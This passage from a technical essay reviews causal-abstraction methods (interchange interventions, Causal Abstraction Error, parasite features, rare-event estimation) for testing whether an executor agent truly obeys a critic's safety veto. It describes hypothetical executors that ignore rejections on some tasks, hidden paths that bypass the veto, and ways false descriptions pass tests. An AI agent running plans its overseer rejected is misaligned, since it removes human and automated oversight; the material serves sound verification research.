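- One action can't count as two interventions with different predicted effects.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the model covers.
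- An action that creates a dependence ruled out by the model's arrows doesn't count as an intervention.

Any rule that meets all four conditions is circular in the way Sofia's is, at least for actions that have some effect. A tester therefore has to give up one of the conditions, usually by relying on a standard from outside the model.

Whether a model passes can depend on the choice of standard. In one of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples, a person can go to any of six positions, three on the left and three on the right. Two of the left positions give a reward of +1, and the third, which is the nearest, gives −1. A model of the undisturbed behaviour predicts a two-thirds chance of +1 after going left. This is correct if "go left" means choosing one of the three left positions at random, but wrong if it means taking the shortest route, which always leads to −1.

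"Reject the plan" is ambiguous in the same way. A tester could draw rejections at random from the critic's past messages, or make the smallest edit that changes an approval into a rejection, and the executor might respond differently to the two. Drawing from past messages better tests how the team normally works, while the smallest edit better isolates the verdict from the rest of the text. Either test is fair if the tester chooses it before seeing the outcomes.

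### When learned blocks keep their causal meaning

Methods that learn features from data, such as directions in activations, can often recover a group, or block, of numbers that together represent something without determining what each number means. Two training runs may produce the same block with different internal coordinates, just as two maps of one town can have their grids at different angles. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) ask in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* which changes of coordinates leave the block's causal role intact.

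They start with an exact constructive abstraction in which each high-level variable has its own block. They prove that every such abstraction still holds after a reversible change of coordinates within each block, followed by a reordering of the coordinates, as long as the value maps and the assignment of coordinates to variables change accordingly. Any other reversible change breaks at least one such abstraction, although a particular abstraction may still hold.

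An example with two variables shows the problem with mixing blocks. Let X₁ be 1 if the critic rejects the plan and 0 if it approves, and let X₂ be 1 if its tone is curt and 0 if it is polite. We can record the same facts in different coordinates, where Y₁ is 1 if X₁ and X₂ differ and 0 if they match, and Y₂ is X₂. This loses no information, but setting the verdict to "approve" now means making Y₁ equal to Y₂, so the right value for Y₁ depends on the current tone. The verdict no longer has its own block, so the abstraction is no longer constructive.

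A tester should therefore swap whole blocks rather than single coordinates within them. If distributed alignment search assigns 256 directions to the verdict, the individual directions may not mean anything on their own. It also follows that an edit found in one model could work in another if the tester can match their blocks.

Zaghw and colleagues tried this with autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. They trained a reference network and ten others on artificial data, and kept the four of the ten that reconstructed the data well enough. They then found edits in the reference network that changed one variable and translated them to those four. The results were close to those from the formula that generated the data, with a normalised squared error of at most 0.012. This case was favourable because the networks' structure matched the formula and the researchers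 knew the true values of the variables. The theorem also assumes that the blocks and an exact abstraction are already known, so a tester can't use it to find where an executor's verdict is.

Merged values remain a problem even when the block is right. If many block values count as "reject", the description doesn't determine which one to insert. Zaghw and colleagues chose the value closest to the current one, the numerical version of the smallest edit to a message. An interchange intervention instead inserts a value from a real source run. If the abstract invariance condition holds, both choices should have the same effect on the outcome, so comparing their effects is another way to check the value map.

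## How should a partial fit be measured?

Few real systems fit a simple description exactly. An executor may halt for 99 rejected plans but run the hundredth, and that one run makes the description false under the definition of constructive abstraction. Beckers and colleagues therefore define approximate abstraction, a fit that holds to a measured degree over a stated set of inputs and interventions. One of their examples is the ideal gas law, which is inaccurate for real gases but very useful for understanding and controlling them.

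### Distance, distribution and aggregation

Start with the error of a single intervention. As before, L(i) is the state that the running system reaches under an intervention i, τ translates that state into the terms of the description, and H(ω(i)) is the state that the description predicts. The error is

e(i) = d(τ(L(i)), H(ω(i))),

where d is a distance that equals 0 when the two states are the same. If every error is 0, the fit is exact.

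The tester has to choose how d measures the difference between the predicted and actual results. Suppose the verdict is set to "reject" on an ordinary task and the executor runs the plan anyway. The description predicts "ordinary, acceptable, reject, halt", but the result is "ordinary, acceptable, reject, run". If d is the share of variables that differ, the error is 0.25. If d compares only the outcomes, the error is 1. Beckers and colleagues leave the choice open because it depends on what the model is for, and they allow a weight of zero for a variable that nobody cares about. For a safety veto, a designer might count running a rejected plan as an error of 1 and halting after an approval as 0.1, since an unnecessary halt only wastes time.

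The tester also has to decide which interventions to include and how much weight, p(i), to give each one. *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (2023) weights them equally by default but lets the modeller emphasise interventions of interest. *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (2023) recommends weights that reflect policymakers' preferences among interventions, which may depend on cost, for example. Weighting by how often each situation comes up in normal use would be a poor choice for a veto, because most tasks are ordinary and most verdicts are approvals.

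Finally, the errors have to be combined into one number. The two main options are

worst-case error = the largest e(i)

average error = the sum of p(i) × e(i).

Beckers and colleagues' basic measure is the worst-case error. A description is an approximate abstraction to within α if no allowed intervention, on any input, gives an error above α. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) reports that other researchers have used both options. It also combines errors across environments, which for an agent team could be different mixes of tasks.

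Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 1 minus the average error across all tested swaps, weighted equally. The error for each swap is the distance between the predicted and actual final outcomes, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't.

### An executor that ignores 1% of verdicts

Suppose the executor follows the critic's verdict on 99% of tasks and judges the plan for itself on the other 1%. The tester swaps verdicts between ordinary and risky tasks, so every swap is informative. The outcome changes as predicted on 99% of swaps, for an error of 0, and doesn't change on the other 1%, for an error of 1. The average error is therefore 0.01, IIA is 99%, and the worst-case error is 1.

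If the tester picks tasks at random, the chance of seeing no failure in n informative swaps is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299, so the tester needs 299 informative swaps for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If only 9.5% of pairs are informative, as in the earlier example with few risky tasks, the tester needs about 3,150 swaps in total.

For a safety veto, the worst case matters more than the average. "The critic has a veto" is a claim about every rejection, so one rejected plan that runs refutes it. The average is also reliable only if future tasks resemble the tested ones. If 1% of tasks escape the veto, an attacker who learned which ones could send only those.

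But the worst-case error is 1 both for this executor and for one that ignores every verdict, so a tester can't use it to tell whether a repair has helped. Sampling can't establish it either, because a failure may remain after any number of successful swaps. A tester should therefore report every failure found, along with an upper limit on the failure rate. For example, if 299 random informative swaps produce no failures, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1%. For a veto, these swaps should all insert rejections into ordinary tasks, because inserting approvals instead tests whether the executor obeys approvals.

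Beckers and colleagues also define measures between the two extremes. One averages over inputs but takes the worst intervention. Another replaces the average with the probability of an error above a chosen size, which suits someone who worries only about serious mistakes. A third also averages over the different ways of carrying out a high-level intervention. In their example, nobody who sets a room to 70°F means to reach that average by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, so such cases should get little weight. Similarly, a tester could give little weight to garbled rejections that the critic almost never writes, unless an attacker can write to the executor's input.

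### A benchmark for the measures themselves

To find out which measures can tell a true description from a false one, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues built the benchmark in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. It contains ten simulated systems with known high-level descriptions:

- a gas of interacting particles, described by a gas law
- a population of predators and prey, described by standard population equations
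- heat flow in one dimension
- heat flow in two dimensions
- a magnet
- a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) that ranks numbers
- a gene network from the fly embryo
- a circuit that adds two-bit numbers
- a circuit of individual transistors
- the MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s, at three levels of detail

None of them is a team of language-model agents.

The researchers also made false versions. One had the top bit of the processor's main register stuck at 0. In another, the description of the adding circuit had an internal carry the wrong way round, but a later rule corrected for it, so the final sum was right.

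They then compared more than thirty measures. Some compare outputs or how outputs respond to changes in the input, some test for information in the internal states, and some compare the effects of interventions. After putting the measures on a common scale, they required a score of at most 0.10 for a true description and at least 0.15 for a false one. Only some of the intervention-based measures, and none of the others, reliably separated true descriptions from false ones.

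Six more experiments each contained one subtle fault. The researchers scored the true and false versions 100 times and checked whether the scores differed significantly. Their measure, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), detected all six faults. The table compares IIA with a reduced version of CAE that doesn't disturb unmapped variables, the parts of the system that the description leaves out.

| Experiment | Fault in the description | IIA | Reduced CAE |
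|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden confounder | omits a resource that changes the final number of prey | missed | missed |
| XOR backup path | omits two variables that can switch the output on | missed | missed |
| Wrong intermediate variable | gives a middle variable the wrong value, and a later rule compensates | missed | detected |
| Spurious mediator | says that a middle variable affects the output when it doesn't | detected | detected |
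| Unreachable states | is wrong about a middle value that no input produces | detected | detected |
| Wrong causal direction | says that a middle variable doesn't affect the output when it does | missed | detected |

The spurious mediator is the fault in "the executor obeys the critic" when the executor really judges the plan for itself.

The last two results for IIA are odd. An interchange intervention inserts only values that occur on some input, so it should not reveal a mistake about a value that never occurs. It should reveal the wrong causal direction, because swapping the middle variable changes the output in the system but not in the description. These two results may therefore reflect how the researchers implemented IIA. The other misses are expected from IIA's definition. In the agent team, the equivalent of the wrong intermediate variable would be describing the critic as rejecting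 acceptable plans and the executor as running rejected ones. Every verdict swap would still give the predicted outcome, because IIA takes the meaning of each message from the description.

### How the Causal Abstraction Error works

CAE is an average error of the kind defined above, with a particular way of choosing interventions. In one version, the tester does the following.

1. Choose at random how many of the description's variables to set, which ones, and what values to give them.
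2. For each value, choose a random low-level state that counts as that value, such as one of many possible rejections.
3. On some of the trials, also overwrite the unmapped variables with random values.
4. Run the system, translate the result, and measure its distance from the prediction.
5. Average the distances over all trials.

The other version starts with random low-level interventions and translates them into high-level ones. Both versions give 0 to exactly the same descriptions, but they can give different scores to a false description.

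Unlike IIA, CAE needs a complete value map, because the tester has to know which messages count as a rejection before choosing one. CAE also draws common and rare values equally often, so a critic's rejections would get as many trials as its approvals.

CAE can also be added up along a chain of descriptions to give an upper limit on the total error. If messages summarise the numbers inside each model call with an error of 0.02, and the designer's description summarises the messages with an error of 0.03, then the description summarises the numbers with an error of at most 0.05. Méloux and colleagues prove this for errors measured by total variation distance, provided that the interventions at each level match up. However, the errors have to be measured in the right terms, because a small difference between two detailed models can become a large one after translation, as Beckers and colleagues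 point out. For instance, adding the word "not" hardly changes the critic's message but may reverse its verdict.

### Disturbing what the description leaves out

Step 3 checks what the stricter 2018 definition of abstraction requires, which is that overwriting an unmapped variable changes nothing that the description mentions.

The XOR experiment shows why this is necessary. The description says that an input X determines a middle variable M, which determines the output Y. The system also contains two unmapped variables, a and b, and its actual rule is

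Y = M or (a XOR b),

where a XOR b is true when exactly one of a and b is true. On undisturbed runs this backup path stays off, so Y always equals M. Interventions on X and M don't turn it on either. But if the tester overwrites a and b with independent random values, they differ half the time, and Y is then true even when M is false.

An agent team could have a similar fault. Suppose the controller stores a retry flag, and the memory contains a note that the user has already given permission. The executor runs the plan if the critic approves, or if exactly one of the flag and the note is present. If the two always appear together, the critic's veto works on every normal run and passes every test that swaps the critic's verdict. But if someone clears the memory and not the flag, the executor runs the plan even when the critic rejects it.

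Text is harder to overwrite than a true-or-false value. If random characters replace a memory entry, the executor could halt only because the text is meaningless. As with verdicts, it is better to copy each unmapped part from a real run. The parts should come from different runs, because a flag and a note copied from the same run would still match.

The evidence for this step comes mostly from the controlled experiments, which the researchers designed to contain such faults. At most two of the ten simulated systems had any unmapped variables to disturb. The paper names the gene network and the adding circuit, but elsewhere describes the circuit as having no unmapped variables. In the experiment with unreachable states, the step also raised the error of the true description, which made the false one harder to pick out.

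### Systems that behave randomly

All the high-level descriptions in the benchmark are deterministic. When the detailed system was random, as with the gas, the researchers compared distributions of results. They had no way to match the random draws in the detailed system to those in a random description, and they leave that case to future work. CAE can therefore support claims about the distribution of an agent team's results, but the researchers have not tested it on claims about single runs.

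An average error also doesn't show whether failures are spread across all tasks or concentrated in a few. Suppose the description says that the executor always halts after a rejection, and the average error is 0.02. The executor might fail to halt 2% of the time on every task, or every time on 2% of tasks and never on the rest. Rerunning each swap ten times would distinguish these cases. In the first case, about 18% of swaps would fail at least once, but hardly any would fail more than twice. In the second, 2% of swaps would fail all ten times. The second pattern is easier for an attacker to exploit but easier to repair, since the failing tasks may have something in common.

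### The cost of finding rare failures

On most of the benchmark's systems, about 30 random interventions were enough to detect a false description almost every time. The gas system needed more because its measurements were noisy. The low count on most systems is encouraging for agent teams, where each intervention requires a costly rerun, but the number a team needs depends on how often its description is wrong.

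The researchers measured this with transformers that rank the numbers in a list. The false description was wrong only when the first number was the smallest, which happens with probability 1/ℓ in a random list of length ℓ. As they increased the length from 2 to 15, the number of interventions needed to refute the description grew in proportion. The network's depth and width made no difference. In general, refuting a description that is wrong on a fraction p of interventions takes a number of tests proportional to 1/p.

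The same calculation as for the 1% executor gives these figures for other failure rates.

| Share of informative swaps that fail | Chance that 30 swaps include a failure | Swaps for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 1% | 26% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 29,956 |

Thirty swaps would usually miss an executor that ignores one verdict in a hundred.

Research on single language models has run into the same problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers harmful outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which are too rare to measure by plain sampling but almost certain to occur if enough people use the model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) make the search more efficient by using signals from the model's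 internal states as it writes to move more of the sampling budget to partial outputs that seem more likely to end in the failure.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead extrapolates from a test to a larger deployment. The method estimates the probability that each query will produce the unwanted behaviour, then measures how quickly this probability rises among the worst queries. In a test of 1,000 queries, the rise from the top 1% to the top 0.1% can be used to predict the probability at the top 0.001%, which corresponds to the worst query in a deployment of 100,000. The forecasts can be sensitive to which queries are in the test.

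A tester could use either method to estimate how likely an executor is to call its tool anyway right after receiving a rejection. This would extend the methods from single models to teams, and the estimates would be least reliable for failures that need several agents to go wrong together. Extrapolation would also miss any kind of failure that never appears in the test, such as one that occurs only in a language nobody tried.

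### Descriptions that hold only on some inputs

A single score can also hide that a description is accurate under some conditions and useless under others. In the benchmark's gas simulation, the ideal gas law had a CAE of 0.02 at low density but close to 1 at high density. "Accurate at low density" would summarize these results better than any average.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) raise the same problem for IIA in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. If 70% of swaps succeed, the description of the network could be mostly right or completely misleading. Earlier studies looked for the largest set of inputs on which every swap succeeded, but a single failed swap was enough to break up a set. Pîslar and colleagues instead combine several descriptions, each for its own group of inputs.

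Researchers trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. In its early layers the network stored the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it stored only the total. In the layers between, no single description of the intermediate steps fitted every input. For instance, the network seemed to have added the first two numbers on some inputs but not on others.

Their method assigns inputs to descriptions as follows.

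1. For each description, try swaps in both directions between every pair of inputs. Score the pair 1 if both succeed, 0.5 if one does, and 0 if neither does.
2. Rank the inputs by how well they swap with the others, and add them to a group in that order for as long as the group's average score meets a chosen IIA.
3. Keep the description with the largest group, remove its inputs, and repeat with the rest.
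4. Assign any remaining inputs to a trivial description, which says only that the network gets from the input to the answer somehow.

The trivial description always passes but explains nothing. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report both the IIA and the strength, which is the share of inputs that have a non-trivial description. Requiring a higher IIA leaves more inputs unexplained.

A second task, working out whether a logical expression is true, had 64 possible inputs. When the researchers required an IIA of 100%, single descriptions covered about half the inputs or fewer, while two of the combinations covered 75% and 88%. When they required only 80%, every description covered all the inputs, so combining them made no difference. The tasks and the network were small. The researchers also formed the groups using the same swaps they scored, so if a task had too many inputs to test them all,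 coverage might be lower on the untested ones.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) builds on this approach. It looks for regions of inputs where a description is fully accurate, then tries to extend them beyond the inputs already analysed.

The same approach works for a critic that can veto plans only in some situations. Suppose 60% of a team's tasks involve payments and 40% involve email. The executor obeys the critic on payments but judges email plans for itself. If informative verdict swaps are spread evenly over the tasks, the description "the executor obeys the critic" has an IIA of 60%. The table shows how many tasks this description can cover at each required IIA if the tester includes all the payment tasks first.

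| Required IIA | Tasks covered | Covered tasks on which the description is false |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | none |
| 90% | 67% | 1 in 10 |
| 80% | 75% | 1 in 5 |
| 60% | 100% | 2 in 5 |

Relaxing the requirement makes the description cover more tasks, but the critic has no veto in any of the added tasks. For a safety claim, it is better to require 100% and accept the smaller coverage. The designer can then write a combined description in which the outcome follows the verdict on payments and the plan on email.

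An operator should be able to check the boundary before a run, for example by checking whether the task involves a payment. "Tasks on which the veto worked" would fit the test results perfectly but wouldn't predict whether the veto will work on the next task. The tester should then confirm the boundary on new tasks, with enough swaps on each side. If they spread 299 forced rejections over all tasks, only about 179 will be on payments. Even if the executor halts on all of those, it could still be ignoring up to 1.7% of rejections on payments, at 95% confidence.

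## Can a false description pass the test?

A false description can pass if the tester can choose from a large enough set of mappings between the system and the description's variables, because one of them will fit whether or not the description is true. A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) shows only that the description fits under some mapping.

### Any network can match any algorithm

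Distributed alignment search rotates a network's activations before swapping part of them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any reversible transformation φ, however complicated, can take the place of the rotation. They proved that for any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, some φ makes every interchange intervention give the predicted output. The proof needs five assumptions:

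- **Countable inputs.** Someone could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is true of text.
- **No lost information.** Two different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
- **Reachable outputs.** At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output, without ties.
- **Enough room.** The algorithm's variables fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
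- **Correct answers.** The network solves the task on every input.

None of these conditions is about how the network reaches its answers. The second and third can fail in real networks, but Sutter and colleagues argue that they usually hold closely enough. They also prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second, if we ignore rounding.

The proof constructs φ as a kind of lookup table. For example, suppose the executor judges plans for itself, and the false description is "the executor obeys the critic". Suppose also that the executor's activations have one pattern on ordinary tasks and another on risky ones.

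1. φ gives each pattern its own number and writes that number into every coordinate. With two coordinates, the ordinary pattern becomes (1, 1) and the risky one (2, 2).
2. Each coordinate now identifies the whole input, so a value map can read any variable from any coordinate. We assign the first coordinate to the verdict.
3. Swapping the first coordinate between the two runs gives (2, 1) and (1, 2). Neither occurs on an undisturbed run, so we can choose which activations they stand for. We let (2, 1) stand for unused activations that make the executor halt, and (1, 2) for unused ones that make it run.

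All four possible swaps now give the predicted outcome, even though the executor never uses the verdict. The description could not have failed the test, because we put its predictions into φ.

### A perfect score on random weights

The theorem shows only that a suitable φ exists. A search might never find one, or might find one that works only on the inputs used in the search. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks to act as φ.

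The first test used hierarchical equality, the earlier task about two pairs of objects. With rotations, the fit was much worse in the network's third layer, which suggests that the variables are easier to find in earlier layers. With the more flexible φ, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer, so this apparent difference disappeared. The most complex φ reached an IIA above 80% even on a network with random weights. One description, in which the network stores the identity of the first object, stayed near 50% with every transformation, but further experiments suggested that φ was too small to extract information that was there.

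The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The description has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the description could be made to fit all of them. At every size, IIA was 100% when the weights were random. A model with random weights can't do the task, so this result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the model answers correctly.

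The largest model began to get the answers right at around training step 3,000. With an eight-layer φ, IIA was nearly perfect throughout training, and even before it began. With rotations, IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that rotations measure what the model has learned, but they say they can't justify it formally, and the IIA of rotations was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy.

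In another experiment, φ was tested on names it had not been trained on. IIA on these names was low, so φ had learned something about particular names rather than a general way to find the variable.

These results create what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. If a network stores a variable in a complicated way, a tester who allows only rotations may reject a true description, but one who allows any transformation will accept false ones. There is no agreed rule for how complex a transformation to allow. Researchers had the same argument about probes, which can also become powerful enough to memorise their answers, and never settled it.

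### Parasite features

Restricting the search to linear transformations rules out lookup tables, but false descriptions can still pass. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a deliberately absurd description of English grammar, in which the gender of the subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural, so "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are".

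They imagine a language model that handles singular and plural correctly, and add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. Let g be the value of the extra neuron, −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine. Let n be the activation along the direction that controls the verb, where negative values give "is" and positive values give "are".

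| State | g | n | g + n | g − n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: the man | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | is |
| Source: the woman | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 | is |
| Base after swapping g + n | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | are |

Swapping g alone does nothing, because no other part of the model uses it. Swapping n alone does nothing either, because both subjects are singular. But a rotation by 45 degrees gives the coordinates g + n and g − n (apart from a scale factor), and swapping the first of these makes the verb plural. The rotation has connected two directions that are unrelated in the model: g, which separates the inputs, and n, which controls the output. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

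In general, a swap of one coordinate under a linear transformation changes the base activations h_b to

h_b + [r · (h_s − h_b)] w,

where h_s is the source activations. The direction r reads the difference between the two runs, and w writes it into the base run. With a rotation, r and w are the same. Other linear transformations let them differ and let w amplify the effect. Sutter and colleagues prove that some invertible linear transformation produces a parasite feature whenever the inputs form two groups that are tight and far enough apart along one direction, and another direction steers the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions, because a rotation can't amplify the difference.

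The experiments used a class of transformations only slightly larger than rotations. Each applies an orthogonal map (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) to all the activations, then an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates, leaving the rest unchanged. In practice, the second map only stretched or shrank the plane of those two coordinates along two perpendicular directions. The swap replaced the first coordinate.

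For the absurd grammar, they trained on 400 pairs of sentences and tested on 50 new ones. In Pythia-1B, the extended transformations shifted the model strongly towards the intended verb form, and did so more consistently than rotations. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swap using an extended transformation multiplied the odds of the intended form by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did just as well, with a factor of about 13, compared with about 12 for the extended transformations. For the real rule, in which the verb agrees with the subject in number, the same method gave a factor of about 74 in Pythia-1B.

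The second experiment tested a plausible description, unlike the gender rule. Llama-3.1-8B answers more than 99% of two-digit additions correctly, and the benchmark *MIB* had suggested that it might use a variable for carrying the one. If so, swapping "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the extended transformations appeared to find it after training on 34,400 pairs.

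Sutter and colleagues then repeated the search with the carry changing the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10, which makes no arithmetical sense. The search succeeded for every number, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%. Success with 10 was therefore little evidence that the model carries the one in this way. When the researchers removed the two coordinates, the model's accuracy on additions fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, whereas removing random pairs left it at about 99.1%. The small drop suggests that the model hardly needs these coordinates for addition, although models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The model might still represent the carry somewhere else.

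A final experiment shows that new test inputs don't always expose a parasite feature. The model judged the sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". The search was for a variable that made sentiment depend on whether the subject was food or entertainment. On nouns and adjectives not used in the search, the swaps multiplied the odds of the intended answer by 37. The distinction between food and entertainment also applies to new words, unlike the lookup table for names, which failed on new names.

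### Illusions and rival descriptions

Sutter and colleagues recount an earlier dispute over a similar effect. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described "interpretability illusions", in which a swap combines a direction that has no effect on the rest of the network with one that is normally dormant but can influence the output. They argued that such a swap misrepresents the network because it uses information that the network does not. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can lie partly along directions that don't affect later layers, so using those directions doesn't make a result false.

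Both points can be right. An ignored direction doesn't prove that there is an illusion, but the description of a veto is about what normally makes the executor halt, so a route that only the swap opens doesn't support it. Parasite features make such routes harder to recognise because both directions can be active in normal use, and the connection between them is what makes them spurious.

A separate problem is that several algorithms can fit the same network. Méloux and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025, and also found that one algorithm can fit different parts of a network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example that is small enough to check by hand. Two circuits both solve hierarchical equality:

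- The first circuit checks whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second pair matches (B₂), then outputs whether B₁ and B₂ agree.
- The second circuit works out the whole answer from all four objects in one step (D₂) and outputs it. It also records whether the first pair matches (D₁), but never uses that record.

If B₁ stands for D₁, and B₂ stands for whether D₁ and D₂ agree, the first circuit is an exact account of the second. This result depends on how the interventions work. Setting B₁ to "match" in the second circuit requires fixing D₁ and also rewriting the rule for D₂ so that it depends only on the second pair. D₁ is like a critic's verdict that no other agent reads, and D₂ is like an executor that decides without it. The intervention resembles the earlier test harness, which changed the verdict and also cancelled the tool call.

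Two descriptions that fit the same system don't have to conflict, since one may be more detailed than the other. If they predict different results for a feasible intervention, the tester should carry it out.

### Does the defence answer the theorem?

Philosophers have discussed this problem for decades. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if running a program only means that a physical system's states can be matched to the program's states, then almost anything runs almost any program. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. Geiger and colleagues point out that the 2025 theorem is a stronger triviality argument because it holds even under causal requirements of this kind.

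They accept the theorem and say that, in a minimal sense, a network does implement every algorithm the theorem covers, because φ would let someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they also want an explanation to help predict what a system will do on new inputs, after further training, or on a task with no clear boundary, since we usually see only a small sample of its behaviour. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by checking each pair for sameness, the child should also manage pairs of arrows, but a contrived mapping gives no reason to expect a network to generalize in this way.

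This is a good answer to the lookup table, which failed as soon as the names changed. Geiger and colleagues are also reassured by how hard the contrived mappings were to learn, but they were hard to learn only for some descriptions. On the mango task, the search reached 100% on a network with random weights.

The answer works less well against parasite features, since the false account of sentiment did extend to new words. It works better if an explanation must also predict the results of new kinds of intervention. The carry variable didn't meet this requirement, because removing it barely affected addition. Geiger and colleagues don't propose a general rule for which transformations to allow, and they expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks. Their defence explains why a contrived fit is a poor explanation, but the tester still has to decide which fits are contrived.

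For a safety claim, there is also a practical reason to reject the minimal sense. A human reviewer who replaces the critic can write messages to the executor but can't apply φ to its activations, so the reviewer can't use a veto that works only through φ.

### What carries over to agent teams

All of these results concern single networks. What follows about teams is inference from how the proofs and experiments work.

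The theorem relies on the tester's freedom to decide which activations a mixed state such as (2, 1) stands for. Most of that freedom is gone if the variables are whole messages or fields that the tester chose before the test. When a tester pastes a rejection into an ordinary run, the result is an actual prompt, and the executor's response to it determines the test result. Parasite features also need a transformation that reads one thing and writes another, which pasting a message can't provide because it only puts the same text in the same place. In the grammar example, no combination of plain swaps of g and n made the verb plural.

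The value map can reintroduce this freedom. Suppose a tester trains a classifier to decide which critic messages count as rejections, using the executor's later actions as the correct answers. Critics usually mention details of the task, so their messages often reveal which task they came from, just as each coordinate did under φ. A powerful classifier could therefore label every message to match the outcome, and the description would fit every undisturbed run even if the executor ignores the critic.

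Swaps would still expose this, as long as the classifier reads only the message. If the same message is put into an ordinary run and a risky one, this executor still carries out the plan in the ordinary run and halts in the risky one, so no single label can predict both outcomes.

That protection disappears if the value map has access to the rest of the run. A language-model judge that reads the whole trace might notice that the executor ran the plan and conclude that the critic's objection was "only advisory". It might have called the same objection a veto if the executor had not run the plan. Having a model rewrite a rejection to suit the base task is also risky. The model reads the source verdict and might add "do not call the tool", which the real critic never writes. The executor could obey that instruction while ignoring ordinary rejections, much as a parasite feature reads gender and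 writes number.

Even a simple value map can produce a false pass if the tester chooses it after seeing the results. Suppose a description has nothing to do with how a team works, so each informative swap has a 50% chance of matching it. The chance of at least 15 matches in 20 swaps is about 2%. If the tester tries 50 value maps and their results are independent, the chance that at least one map gets 15 or more matches is about 65%. If the tester then tries the best map on 20 new swaps, its chance of getting 15 or more matches again is only about 2%.

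### Safeguards against a false pass

The first safeguard is to fix the mapping before running any swaps. Besides agreeing on which edits change the verdict, the designer and tester should write down which message or field represents each variable, which values count as the same, and what counts as halting. A fixed rule for reading an approve-or-reject field is safer than a model used as a judge. If they need a judge, they should fix its model and prompt, and show it only the message it has to classify. If they find a better mapping from the results, they can adopt it but must then test it on new runs.

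The new runs should also differ meaningfully from the old ones. If the tester developed the value map on tasks about payments, the held-out tasks could involve different customers, tools or kinds of request. Because parasite features can still pass the test on new inputs, it's worth holding out a kind of intervention as well. The tester might choose the mapping using only verdict swaps, then test it on interventions that change the plan but keep the verdict fixed.

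The third safeguard is to test false descriptions in the same way as the real one. One control is an absurd rule, like a carry that adds 7. For the team, the tester could try "the executor runs the plan exactly when the critic's message has an even number of words". Another control, similar to the network with random weights, applies the real description to a team for which it is certainly false, such as one whose controller never shows the critic's message to the executor. A score of 96% for the real description supports it if the controls score about 50%, but not if they also reach 96%. In that case, the tester should restrict the mapping until the controls fail.

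*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* uses false descriptions in a similar way in its benchmark. The paper warns that the Causal Abstraction Error makes contrived mappings harder to construct but doesn't rule them out.

The controls matter most when the variable is inside a model, as with an executor that makes a silent decision. The tester then has to search the model's activations, and both the theorem and the problem of parasite features apply directly. Restricting the search to rotations and a few directions reduces the risk, but the GPT-2 Medium result suggests it may not remove it. As a further check, Sutter and colleagues move the activations around the plane that the search found and map how the output changes. For the real grammar rule, the same direction could both separate the inputs and change the output, whereas for the gender rule and the carry,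 the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output.

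## What have interventions shown about the roles agents are given?

A role name such as "reviewer" or "chair" implies a rule for what an agent does with other agents' work. In the experiments below, researchers changed the work an agent received, removed an agent, or inserted errors into the documents that agents pass on. They usually measured whether a role had any effect, which is easier than showing that it works as its name implies.

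### Senior agents that weigh, verify or relay

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, studied agents that turn their subordinates' reports into a final decision. Their benchmark, RI-Bench, uses three institutions whose rules give the senior person a clear duty:

- At ICLR, a machine-learning conference, an area chair weighs a paper's reviews and recommends a decision, which a program chair then makes.
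- A judge of the US Supreme Court verifies lawyers' statements against the record of the case.
- The chair of a UK parliamentary committee relays witnesses' evidence, including the limits that witnesses placed on it.

The researchers prepared the subordinates' material in advance and kept the underlying case fixed. For each paper, they reversed which side had the majority of reviews. In each court case, they put a false procedural fact, such as the wrong lower-court ruling, into one side's argument, then moved it to the other side's. In each inquiry, they added two limitations, such as a small sample, to one claim by each of two witnesses.

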